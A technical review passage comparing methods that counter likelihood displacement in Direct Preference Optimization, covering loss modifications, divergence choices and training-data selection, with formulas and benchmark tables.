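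"DPOP" usually stands for DPO-Positive, but Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, uses it for an unrelated method. That method pushes down a third response, the one the reference model produces by always picking the most likely token, but only while the model being trained still gives the dispreferred response a higher likelihood than the preferred one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares the model's answers with those of a strong baseline, it raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate from 41.8% under DPO to 46.4%. Sun chose the settings by their scores on the same benchmark, which inflates the result.

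Sun's method is not designed to prevent over-rejection. The response it pushes down may be good, and Sun leaves distinguishing good responses from bad ones to future work. But that response consists of the model's most likely tokens, and pushing those down spreads probability out instead of concentrating it.

### Weakening the push on the dispreferred response

Several methods multiply the dispreferred response's log-ratio by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

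$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_+ - f\,\Delta_-]\big)$$

These methods differ in how they choose the factor $f$. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same factor for every pair, either fixed or changing steadily during training. Gate-DPO computes it from the current probability of each dispreferred response. ACPO, Huang and colleagues' method for vision-language models, computes it from the margin and the length of the responses.

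A lower factor makes it easier for the preferred response to rise, but the margin then grows more slowly. The example from the section on gradient entanglement shows the trade-off. There the squared norms of the two gradients were 4 (preferred) and 9 (dispreferred), and their inner product was 5:

| Factor $f$ | Change, preferred | Change, dispreferred | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
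| 0.95 | −0.75 | −3.55 | +2.8 |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | −1.75 | +2 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

With a factor $f$ of 0.95, the preferred response's probability still falls, and at 0.5 the dispreferred response's probability starts to rise. Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off for a single step. Compared with DPO, their loss changes the preferred response's log-probability by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g_+, g_-\rangle$ and their measure of the margin by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\,(\langle g_+, g_-\rangle - \|g_-\|^2)$. In a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, the first expression was positive for 71% of UltraFeedback test pairs and the second was negative for 82%. For most pairs, a lower factor therefore helps the preferred response but narrows the margin. Raising the factor above 1, to 1.05, soon made Llama 3 8B produce unreadable text.

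Yang and colleagues recommend a factor close to 1, which keeps most of the margin. With a fixed factor of 0.95, perplexity on the preferred responses in the UltraFeedback test set was 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO. This means the typical token had a probability of about 22%, against 5% for DPO. The benefit of DPO-Shift was far smaller on Pythia-410M, where preferred responses still fell by 10.60. The models, datasets and schedules all differed, so a factor that works in one setting may not work in another.

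Gate-DPO sets the factor to

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - \tau)\big)$$

where $s$ measures how likely the model currently finds the dispreferred response. In one version, $s$ is the typical (geometric mean) probability of its tokens and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.10. If the typical token has a probability of 0.2, the factor is 0.99 and training proceeds almost as in DPO. At 0.1 the factor is 0.5, and at 0.05 it is 0.08. In the other version, $s$ is the probability that marks off the least likely tenth of the tokens, and $\tau$ is 0.005. The factor then never drops below 0.44.

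The gate also keeps the upward push on the preferred response substantial for longer. In DPO, a large fall in the dispreferred response widens the margin, which shrinks the updates for both responses. The gate makes that fall count for less. The method adds less than 5% to training time and also works with other losses. On Pythia-410M, it turned DPO-Shift's fall of 10.60 in the preferred responses into a rise of 1.2 to 1.6, and IPO's fall of 0.95 into a rise of about 1.

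The argument for Gate-DPO is that only very unlikely responses need a weaker push. The experiments don't establish this, because the factor that scales the push averaged about 0.6 to 0.7 over training, well below the values that Yang and colleagues recommend for DPO-Shift. A DPO-Shift run with a fixed factor of 0.65 would show whether it matters which responses get the weaker push. The best threshold also varies between models and datasets. For the whole-response version on Pythia-410M, thresholds below 0.05 did not stop the probability of preferred responses from falling.

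A weaker downward push can also leave the dispreferred response too likely. In LLaMA-7B, one version of the gate made dispreferred responses slightly more likely than before training. Raising the probability of the preferred response can also raise that of the dispreferred one when their gradients overlap, and the gate weakens the downward push that would normally counteract this.

Bounded-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, limits how much the loss can gain from the dispreferred response. It replaces that response's probability with a mixture of the trained and reference probabilities:

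$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture can't drop below half the reference probability, so reducing the dispreferred response's probability to zero adds only $\log 2$ (0.69) to the expression in square brackets. Any further reduction in the loss has to come from the preferred response. The joint fall has a loss of 1.41, compared with 0.57 for the intended outcome. For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that if the loss falls at every step, the preferred response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability.

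This protection also limits how far Bounded-DPO pushes down long dispreferred responses. Once the dispreferred response's log-probability has fallen by 5, the weight on its gradient, relative to the preferred response's, is about 1% of its initial value. In a 200-token response, that fall lowers the typical token's probability by only about 2.5%. Bounded-DPO therefore stops pushing a long response down while its tokens are still nearly as likely as before. This may be fine when the dispreferred response is only a little worse, but it could be a problem when the response is dangerous.

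### Setting a target for the margin or for each response

IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error:

$$\left(\Delta_+ - \Delta_- - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target margin is 5. If the margin exceeds 5, the gradient changes sign and pulls the two responses back together, whereas DPO keeps pushing them apart. This limits how far the dispreferred response falls. But IPO's loss still depends only on the margin, so it is 81 for both the joint fall and the intended outcome. A smaller margin makes a large joint fall less likely without ruling it out, which fits the slight fall that remained in the Pythia comparison. Training also doesn't hit the target exactly, and the average margin on held-out pairs was 8.48.

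Cal-DPO adds a target for each response. In the form that *Gradient-Gated DPO* tests, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_+ - \Delta_-]\big) + (\Delta_+ - c)^2 + (\Delta_- + c)^2, \qquad c = \frac{1}{2\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred response should gain 5 in log-probability and the dispreferred one should lose 5. The joint fall now has a loss of 730, and the intended outcome has a loss of 58. The squared terms account for nearly all of the loss, so Cal-DPO behaves more like regression towards two fixed values than like DPO. On Pythia-410M, preferred responses gained only 1.03, well short of the target of 5.

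Fixed targets don't depend on how good or bad a response is. A fall of 5 in log-probability makes a response about 150 times less likely. That may be too little for instructions that could hurt someone, and it is more than necessary for a decent summary that narrowly lost its comparison. A developer can change $\beta$, but only for all pairs at once.

Proximalised preference optimisation (PRO), from Guo and colleagues, approximates the full regulariser that DPO computes only in part. The exact version covers all possible responses and would take far too long to compute, so PRO lumps every response outside the training data together and treats them as one "hyper response". The probability of this group is simply one minus the probabilities of the labelled responses, so PRO needs no extra sampling. The loss is

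$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\hat s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[-\tfrac12\log\big(4q(1-q)\big)\Big], \qquad q = \sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the implicit reward, and $\hat s(y)$ is positive for responses that won their comparisons and negative for those that lost. The first term raises or lowers each response separately. The second term is zero when two responses have equal implicit rewards and grows with the difference between those rewards.

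The hyper response fixes the overall level of the implicit rewards. Long labelled responses have tiny probabilities, so the hyper response has a probability of almost 1 under both the trained and the reference model, and its implicit reward stays close to zero. Comparing a labelled response with it penalises any large move away from the reference. If the implicit rewards of both responses in a pair fall by the same amount, only their comparisons with the hyper response change. Guo and colleagues found that preferred responses became more likely under PRO.

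PRO requires a suitable value of $\alpha$. Below a threshold, the first term can keep falling and the loss may have no minimum. Guo and colleagues also trained Pythia-6.9B on individual responses labelled as desired or undesired, after discarding 99% of the desired ones. The model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses was 6% with $\alpha = 2.5$, 57% with $\alpha = 17.5$ and 52% with $\alpha = 25$. When they discarded 99% of the undesired responses instead, the win rate stayed between 48% and 51% for every $\alpha$ they tried.

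### Separate incentives for the two responses

A loss can also have one term for each response, so that progress on one doesn't reduce the pressure on the other. An example is DIL-BCE, one of the losses that Chen and colleagues analyse:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta_+) - \log\sigma(-\Delta_-)$$

The weight on the preferred response's gradient is $\sigma(-\Delta_+)$, which depends only on that response. In the joint fall, this weight is almost 1, so the preferred response is pushed up almost as strongly as possible, while the weight on the dispreferred response is almost zero. Under DPO, both weights would shrink together. The loss is 12.0 for the joint fall and 0.13 for the intended outcome. Lin and Han's separate terms for correct and wrong solutions follow the same principle.

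Using separate loss terms for the preferred and dispreferred responses only changes how much weight each gradient gets. The gradients still affect each other because both responses share a network. Chen and colleagues found that DIL-BCE usually kept the ratio of these weights within the range where the preferred response's probability doesn't fall and the dispreferred one's doesn't rise. With DDRO, another loss with separate terms, the ratio left that range when they trained Pythia-2.8B.

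They therefore propose reward calibration, which works with any of these losses. It rescales the two gradients so that the ratio of their weights is

$$r^* = \frac{\|g_-\|}{\|g_+\|}$$

This is the middle of the acceptable range on a logarithmic scale, so it leaves the most room for error in either direction. In the example with squared norms of 4 and 9, $r^*$ is 1.5. Calibrated DPO raises the preferred response by 0.8 and lowers the dispreferred one by 1.2, whereas ordinary DPO lowered both, by 1 and 4 respectively. The margin grows by 2 instead of 3.

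To save computation, the method estimates the norms from the last layer and smooths them over many steps. Training Mistral 7B took 11.4 hours with calibration and 11 hours without it. Calibrated training moved the two responses in the intended directions more often, usually after a short initial phase. But the smoothed ratio is an average, so individual pairs can still fall outside their own acceptable range.

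For ambiguous pairs, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* avoids a fixed DPO-style loss. It uses each pair to evaluate small changes to the model, favouring those that make the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely.

### Changing the divergence

DPO starts from an RLHF problem with a KL penalty, and other penalties lead to other losses. An f-divergence measures the difference between two distributions by applying a function $f$ to the ratio of their probabilities, $t = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The loss becomes

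$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_+) - \beta f'(t_-)\big)$$

where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$, and $t_+$ and $t_-$ are the ratios for the two responses. Setting $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the KL divergence and ordinary DPO.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for choosing $f$. Under mild assumptions, $f'(t)$ must go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero for this loss to follow from the RLHF problem. The minimum of $f$ must also be at $t = 1$ or above for the loss to resist displacement.

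The second condition is needed because the same loss also follows from a weaker problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If a response outside the dataset has an equal or higher reward, the best policy for the weaker problem moves probability to it, and every response in the dataset can fall at least to the ratio where $f$ is smallest. For the KL divergence that ratio is $1/e$, so even the preferred response ends up with at most 37% of its reference probability. If the minimum is at 1 or above, this argument no longer implies a fall. Pipano and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

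The SquaredPO loss uses $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at 1. Its derivative is $(\log t)/t$, so the loss amounts to DPO with $\beta$ divided by $t$ for each response. When a response becomes less likely, its effective $\beta$ rises and the loss flattens out sooner. The derivative peaks at $t = e$, so the loss does not reward making a preferred response more than about 2.7 times as likely as before, which is a very small change for a whole answer.

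Training Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries with SquaredPO still made preferred responses less likely, but by much less than training with DPO. Of the preferred responses that became less likely during the first pass over the data, 99.6% became even less likely in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

### Whether better likelihoods give better outputs

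The table compares each remedy with DPO on models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. All the scores are percentages except those for MT-Bench, on which a judge gives marks out of 10:

| Remedy | Model and test | DPO | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added likelihood term | Qwen2.5-7B, following precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.7 | 73.5 |
| DPO-Positive | Same | 72.7 | 72.5 |
| Bounded-DPO | Same | 72.7 | 74.3 |
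| DPO-Shift, best of 16 settings | Llama 3 8B, MT-Bench | 6.51 | 6.74 |
| DPO-Shift, best of 16 settings | Qwen 2 7B, MT-Bench | 6.88 | 7.04 |
| PRO | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 18.4 | 20.2 |
| Reward calibration | Qwen2.5-7B, average of six benchmarks | 44.8 | 45.3 |
| SquaredPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 29.6 | 29.2 |

Most of the differences are too small to support firm conclusions. IFEval has 541 instructions, so a score of 73% has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Only 7 of the 16 DPO-Shift settings beat DPO on Llama, and only 3 did on Qwen. Gate-DPO has no standard benchmark results. Its gated models won 52% to 69% of comparisons with their ungated counterparts. These comparisons all used the same 30 prompts, and the judge assessed only closeness to a reference answer.

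Raising the likelihood of preferred responses also doesn't reliably improve answers. Lowering DPO-Shift's factor kept raising that likelihood, but at 0.5 the MT-Bench score was 6.12 on Llama and 6.15 on Qwen, well below DPO's. Yang and colleagues suggest that such models overfit the preferred responses and learn too little from the contrast with the dispreferred ones. In Cho and colleagues' experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the added likelihood term slightly lowered accuracy on grade-school maths, from 27.5% to 26.9%, while Bounded-DPO raised it to 30.0%.

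The remedies help more when DPO itself goes wrong, which happens more in long training runs. Pipano and colleagues compared their models' summaries with those of the untrained model. After one pass over the data, DPO won 51.8% of comparisons and SquaredPO 50.8%. After four passes, DPO won only 34.7%, while SquaredPO still won 51.0%. In Guo and colleagues' experiments with Pythia-6.9B, DPO's answers grew much longer and its win rate dropped as training went on, while PRO's length and win rate stayed steady.

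Although SquaredPO was stable, it hardly improved the summaries, with a win rate of 51% against the untrained model. It used standard DPO settings, so better tuning might help. The evidence for PRO is stronger, because Guo and colleagues tried several values of $\beta$ for each method and compared the best results. On Mistral 7B, PRO scored 6.06 on MT-Bench, against 5.52 for DPO, and 29.0 on IFEval, against 19.2.

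Chen and colleagues report the largest improvement. On Mistral 7B, reward calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4 and DDRO's from 16.5 to 36.3. It changed the scores of losses that already worked well by less than half a point. But without calibration, DPO and DDRO had identical scores, to two decimal places, on three of the six benchmarks, and both scored 22.7% on a set of multiple-choice science questions, about what guessing would give. Yet the same DPO model solved 37.6% of grade-school maths problems, as many as the models that trained successfully. A fault in training or evaluation could explain this pattern at least as well as likelihood displacement. On Qwen2.5-7B, calibration raised DPO's score by half a point, which is probably a better guide to its effect on a DPO run that hasn't failed.

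## Remedies that change the training data

A developer can also keep the DPO loss and change the preference pairs used for training. The safest pairs would contain two clearly different responses, and the model would already assign a fairly high probability to the dispreferred one. Such pairs are hard to get because a model's own responses are likely but often similar to each other, while responses from other sources differ more but are less likely under the model.

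### Removing pairs that are too alike

The most direct remedy is to score every pair for similarity and drop the highest-scoring ones, as Razin and colleagues did with the CHES score in their safety experiment. This discards most of the data, since the filtering worked well only when they kept no more than about 15% of the pairs.

A filter like this can also remove useful pairs whose responses differ only slightly. A correct solution and a copy with one wrong step are very similar, but the contrast between them shows exactly where the error is. Lin and Han's maths pairs were of this kind, and training on them improved the model when the loss had a separate term for each response. A similarity score doesn't measure whether a small difference matters, so the filter may discard such a pair along with a pair of interchangeable refusals.

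*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* tests a less compute-intensive filter that drops a pair if the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses differ by 3 or less. This hardly changed DPO's results. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate went from 32.6% to 32.9% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 24.1% to 23.9% for Mistral 7B Instruct. The result is weak evidence about CHES filtering, because two responses can be equally likely without being alike. For example, this filter would drop two unrelated answers that both have log-probabilities of −120, but keep two answers at −120 and −125 that differ only in one surprising number.

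### Choosing pairs by reward

Many developers sample several answers from the model, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this still works with many more samples. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

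They then chose responses by their position in the distribution of rewards for each prompt, which was roughly a bell curve. With 400 samples per prompt, the length-adjusted win rates were as follows:

| Reward of the dispreferred response | Preferred response has the highest reward | Preferred response is two standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
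| One standard deviation below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4% | – |

The original model scored 23.8%, so even the worst choice of pairs improved it. Pairs with nearly equal rewards helped least, and the training loss for the closest of them hardly fell. The dispreferred response's reward could be anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it with little effect on the result, and results were clearly worse only when the response with the very lowest reward was used.

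Xiao and colleagues explain this as overfitting to outliers. They argue that the gap between the highest and lowest rewards grows with the number of samples until the DPO loss flattens out and the model stops learning. But they confuse the reward model's scores with the implicit rewards in the DPO loss, which are zero for every pair at the start of training. The responses in a pair with extreme scores may still be easier to tell apart, and the best-against-worst pairs did reach the lowest training loss.

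Squeezing is another possible explanation. The worst of 400 answers is about three standard deviations below the mean, and the model rarely writes anything that bad. Such an answer may contain many unlikely tokens, and pushing them down does little to improve the model's usual answers. The experiment also used $\beta = 0.01$ for this model, which lets DPO push responses very far apart. However, the researchers measured win rates and training loss, not the log-probabilities that would show whether squeezing occurred.

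For developers with fewer samples, they suggest pairing the best of all the samples with the worst of five random ones, which they describe as a stand-in for an answer two standard deviations below the mean. In a bell curve, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but the table suggests that this makes little difference. With 400 samples, this method scored 49.1%. An earlier DPO run by another group had reached 48.2% with only five, so the benefit of the extra sampling may be small.

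### The quality of the preferred response

The choice of preferred response seems to matter more than the choice of dispreferred one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected five responses to each of about 42,000 prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on different preferred–dispreferred pairs. With the worst response as the dispreferred one, changing the preferred response from the second-worst to the best raised the length-adjusted win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. With the best response as the preferred one, changing the dispreferred response from the second-best to the worst raised it only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

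Improving the preferred responses also widens the gap between them and the dispreferred ones, so the researchers tested the two effects separately. Raising the quality of both responses while keeping the gap about the same added 7 to 9 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same preferred responses added only about 1 point.

Pan and colleagues derive a formula that helps to explain this. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions from which the preferred and dispreferred responses come, and the two are drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

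$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and dispreferred responses drawn from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the trained model can only be as good as the preferred responses. The formula describes an ideal optimum, but not how training reaches it. One of their theorems states that a response outside the dataset keeps its probability during training. That can't be true of a network whose responses share parameters, and Ren and Sutherland found large changes in the probability of responses that never appeared in training.

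The finding therefore shows that good preferred responses improve the result on AlpacaEval 2.0, but not that they prevent over-rejection of other acceptable answers. Scores on the other benchmarks, such as grade-school maths, moved much less.

### On-policy sampling and its limit

Sampling both responses from the model itself makes squeezing less likely, because training then pushes down fewer unlikely tokens. Pan and colleagues examine a special case, in which the developer keeps the preferred responses fixed and samples the dispreferred ones from the current model at every step, without a judge. If $\beta$ is small, the downward pushes almost cancel out on average, which largely removes the source of over-rejection. But DPO then comes close to SFT on the preferred responses, with an added penalty for moving away from the reference model. In their experiments, this training scored 37.6%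 on one dataset and 19.0% on another, compared with 35.8% and 18.7% for SFT.

A small amount of on-policy data may be enough. When on-policy dispreferred responses made up a tenth of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. With a fifth, it was 39.2%. When the preferred responses were worse, a tenth raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%. In the first case, however, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

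On-policy sampling does nothing to make the two responses in a pair different, which is why Razin and colleagues' on-policy pairs so often contained two refusals. Drawing more samples and pairing answers with clearly different rewards should help, although such answers can still share most of their wording.

### SFT on both responses before DPO

Ren and Sutherland tried to get some of the benefit of on-policy data from a fixed dataset. They ran SFT on both the preferred and dispreferred responses, then ordinary DPO on the same pairs. The SFT stage makes the dispreferred responses more likely, so DPO no longer pushes down very unlikely text. It also raises the probability of other answers that resemble either response, many of which are acceptable.

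Squeezing became weaker. Texts outside the pairs lost probability more slowly during DPO, and the top-ranked tokens gained less. The researchers also asked two AI judges to compare the model's answers with those of a model that had gone through SFT on preferred responses only, followed by the same DPO training:

| Passes of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
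| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the model was slightly worse, as expected after training it to imitate dispreferred responses. After DPO, both judges rated it better, though their estimates of the improvement differed by up to 14 points.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* reports a less favourable test of this method on Pythia-410M. The table shows changes in log-probability relative to the SFT model:

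| Text | Ordinary SFT, then DPO | SFT on both responses, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses | −11.90 | −12.20 |
| Dispreferred responses | −26.35 | −23.26 |
| Unrelated texts | −27.55 | −20.27 |

The preferred responses fell just as far as before, and the paper concludes that a better starting point does not solve the problem. At least one of the figures for the new method must be wrong, because the paper gives its margin as 8.86, but the changes in the table imply 11.06.

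The two studies disagree less than this conclusion suggests, because they emphasise different measurements. Ren and Sutherland support the method with results on other texts, the top-ranked tokens and win rates. In the Pythia test, too, unrelated texts fell by about a quarter less than under ordinary DPO, and the dispreferred responses fell less in all four models tested. But the method did not protect the preferred responses. This suggests that they fell more because of their coupling with the dispreferred responses than because of squeezing. Extra SFT does not remove that coupling, and might strengthen it by training the model on both responses to the same prompt.

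The starting points also differ, because each change is measured from that run's own SFT model, and SFT on both responses may leave some texts more likely than ordinary SFT does. A text whose log-probability starts 5 higher and then falls by 12 ends up more likely than one that falls by 12 from the original level. Comparing the final log-probabilities would show whether this happened. The Pythia study also reports no win rates for this method, so we can't tell whether Ren and Sutherland's improvement in answers would have appeared there. When the researchers added the token-based version of Gate-DPO's gate, the log-probability of the preferred responses rose by 1.15. The gate had raised it by 1.30 without the extra SFT, so the gate probably accounts for most of that recovery.

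### Treating near-tied pairs as ties

Some pairs are hard to rank because neither response is clearly better. The Llama 3 developers discarded pairs with similar responses. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point this out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* and propose keeping such pairs and labelling them as ties.

This requires a preference model that allows ties. One of the two they use, the Rao-Kupper model, adds a threshold $\alpha$ to the Bradley-Terry model. If $d$ is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses, then

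$$p(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad p(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(d - \alpha)\,\sigma(-d - \alpha)$$

They set $\alpha = \log 3$, so that two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. For a pair labelled as a tie, the loss is $-\log p(\text{tie})$, which rises from 0.69 at $d = 0$ to 1.05 at $d = 1.4$. The tie loss therefore pulls the two implicit rewards together. Ordinary DPO would push them apart, because its loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22 over the same increase in $d$.

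In translation experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation marked as preferred, made the model's translations worse, and the same happened with summaries. The two losses that model ties avoided this decline and kept the trained model closer to the reference model.

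These losses remove the incentive to push down one of two equally good answers. But the tie loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so it does not change if both lose the same amount of log-probability. Keeping the trained model closer to the reference model should limit such falls but not rule them out.

### Using near-tied pairs only for comparisons

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* uses close pairs without calculating a loss gradient on them. Its method, ComPO, uses a comparison oracle, a test whose only output is whether one version of a model is better than another. A version passes if it makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred response less likely. A version that makes both responses less likely fails, even if it widens the margin between them.

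ComPO first trains the model with DPO on pairs whose log-probabilities differ by more than 3. It then uses the closer pairs as follows:

1. Make about 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the model's last layer, one at a time, and test each change on a close pair.
2. Add up the changes that passed and subtract those that failed, to get an overall direction.
3. Discard the smallest entries in that direction, leaving about 1% of the last layer.
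4. Move the model in that direction, further if more changes passed. Skip the update if 20% or fewer passed.

A conference paper introduced the method in 2025, and the 2026 version adds a check on how far the model has moved. The model answers unlabelled prompts, and ComPO takes smaller steps if those answers have become much more likely than under the reference model. The 2026 version also reuses close pairs that recently led to an update. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

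| Model | DPO | DPO, then ComPO | With the check and reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.3% | 16.2% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.7% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 38.3% | 40.0% | 42.6% |

The scores improved for every model, but the gains may be smaller than they look. In the 2025 experiments, the main result for Mistral 7B Instruct was 26.2%, compared with 24.1% for DPO. The 26.2% figure matches the best of five runs, which averaged 25.0%. On Arena-Hard, the same model's score fell from 14.4% to 10.5%.

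The gains probably don't come from reversing likelihood displacement either. In one test on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the preferred response's log-probability rose from −46.76 to −46.73 and the dispreferred one's fell from −47.41 to −47.52. These changes are tiny next to the falls of 10 or more that DPO can cause. Restricting updates to the last layer may itself offer some protection, because Razin and colleagues traced the fall in probability of single-token responses to changes in the hidden embeddings.

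### Which model should write the dispreferred responses

Developers often train a smaller "student" model to prefer a stronger "teacher" model's answers to its own. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* that wrong answers from an even smaller model work better as the rejected examples than the student's own mistakes.

The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each student first went through SFT on about 76,000 programming solutions by GPT-4o, then DPO on about 24,000 other problems. The preferred response was always a correct GPT-4o solution, and the dispreferred one failed at least one test. Only the source of the wrong solutions varied. In all 18 combinations of student and smaller model, using the smaller model's wrong solutions led to better results than using the student's own, whether the student wrote its own before or after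 SFT. Results on maths problems were similar.

Three further experiments on programming looked for the reason:

- **Mixing sources.** For the 14B student, replacing all its own mistakes with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised the average success rate from 59.7% to 63.3%. The rate rose with the Llama model's share.
- **Breaking the link to the prompt.** Wrong solutions still helped more than gibberish of the same length when the researchers assigned them to different problems, and even when they also shuffled the code. Part of the benefit therefore comes from pushing down code in general, not from correcting particular mistakes.
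- **Selecting by likelihood.** From a fixed pool of wrong solutions, the less likely ones under the student's reference model gave better results than the likelier ones. For solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rates were 63.1% and 61.9%. The direction was the same for every source.

The last result seems to contradict the squeezing account, in which pushing down unlikely responses does more damage. Both could hold if the damage also depends on how similar the rejected response is to a correct one. After SFT on the teacher's solutions, a student's mistakes are often near misses that share most of their code with a correct solution, so pushing them down can also suppress correct code. A less likely mistake probably shares less code with one. Cai and colleagues give a similar explanation, that near misses provide less useful contrast.

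Squeezing may also do little harm on this task. If the model's most likely solution is usually correct, concentrating probability on it raises the average success rate, even if other correct solutions become rarer. In open-ended writing, the same concentration could remove answers that users want. Tracking the log-probabilities of several correct solutions to each problem, including some that were not in the training data, would show whether weaker models' mistakes reduce over-rejection or only make it less harmful.
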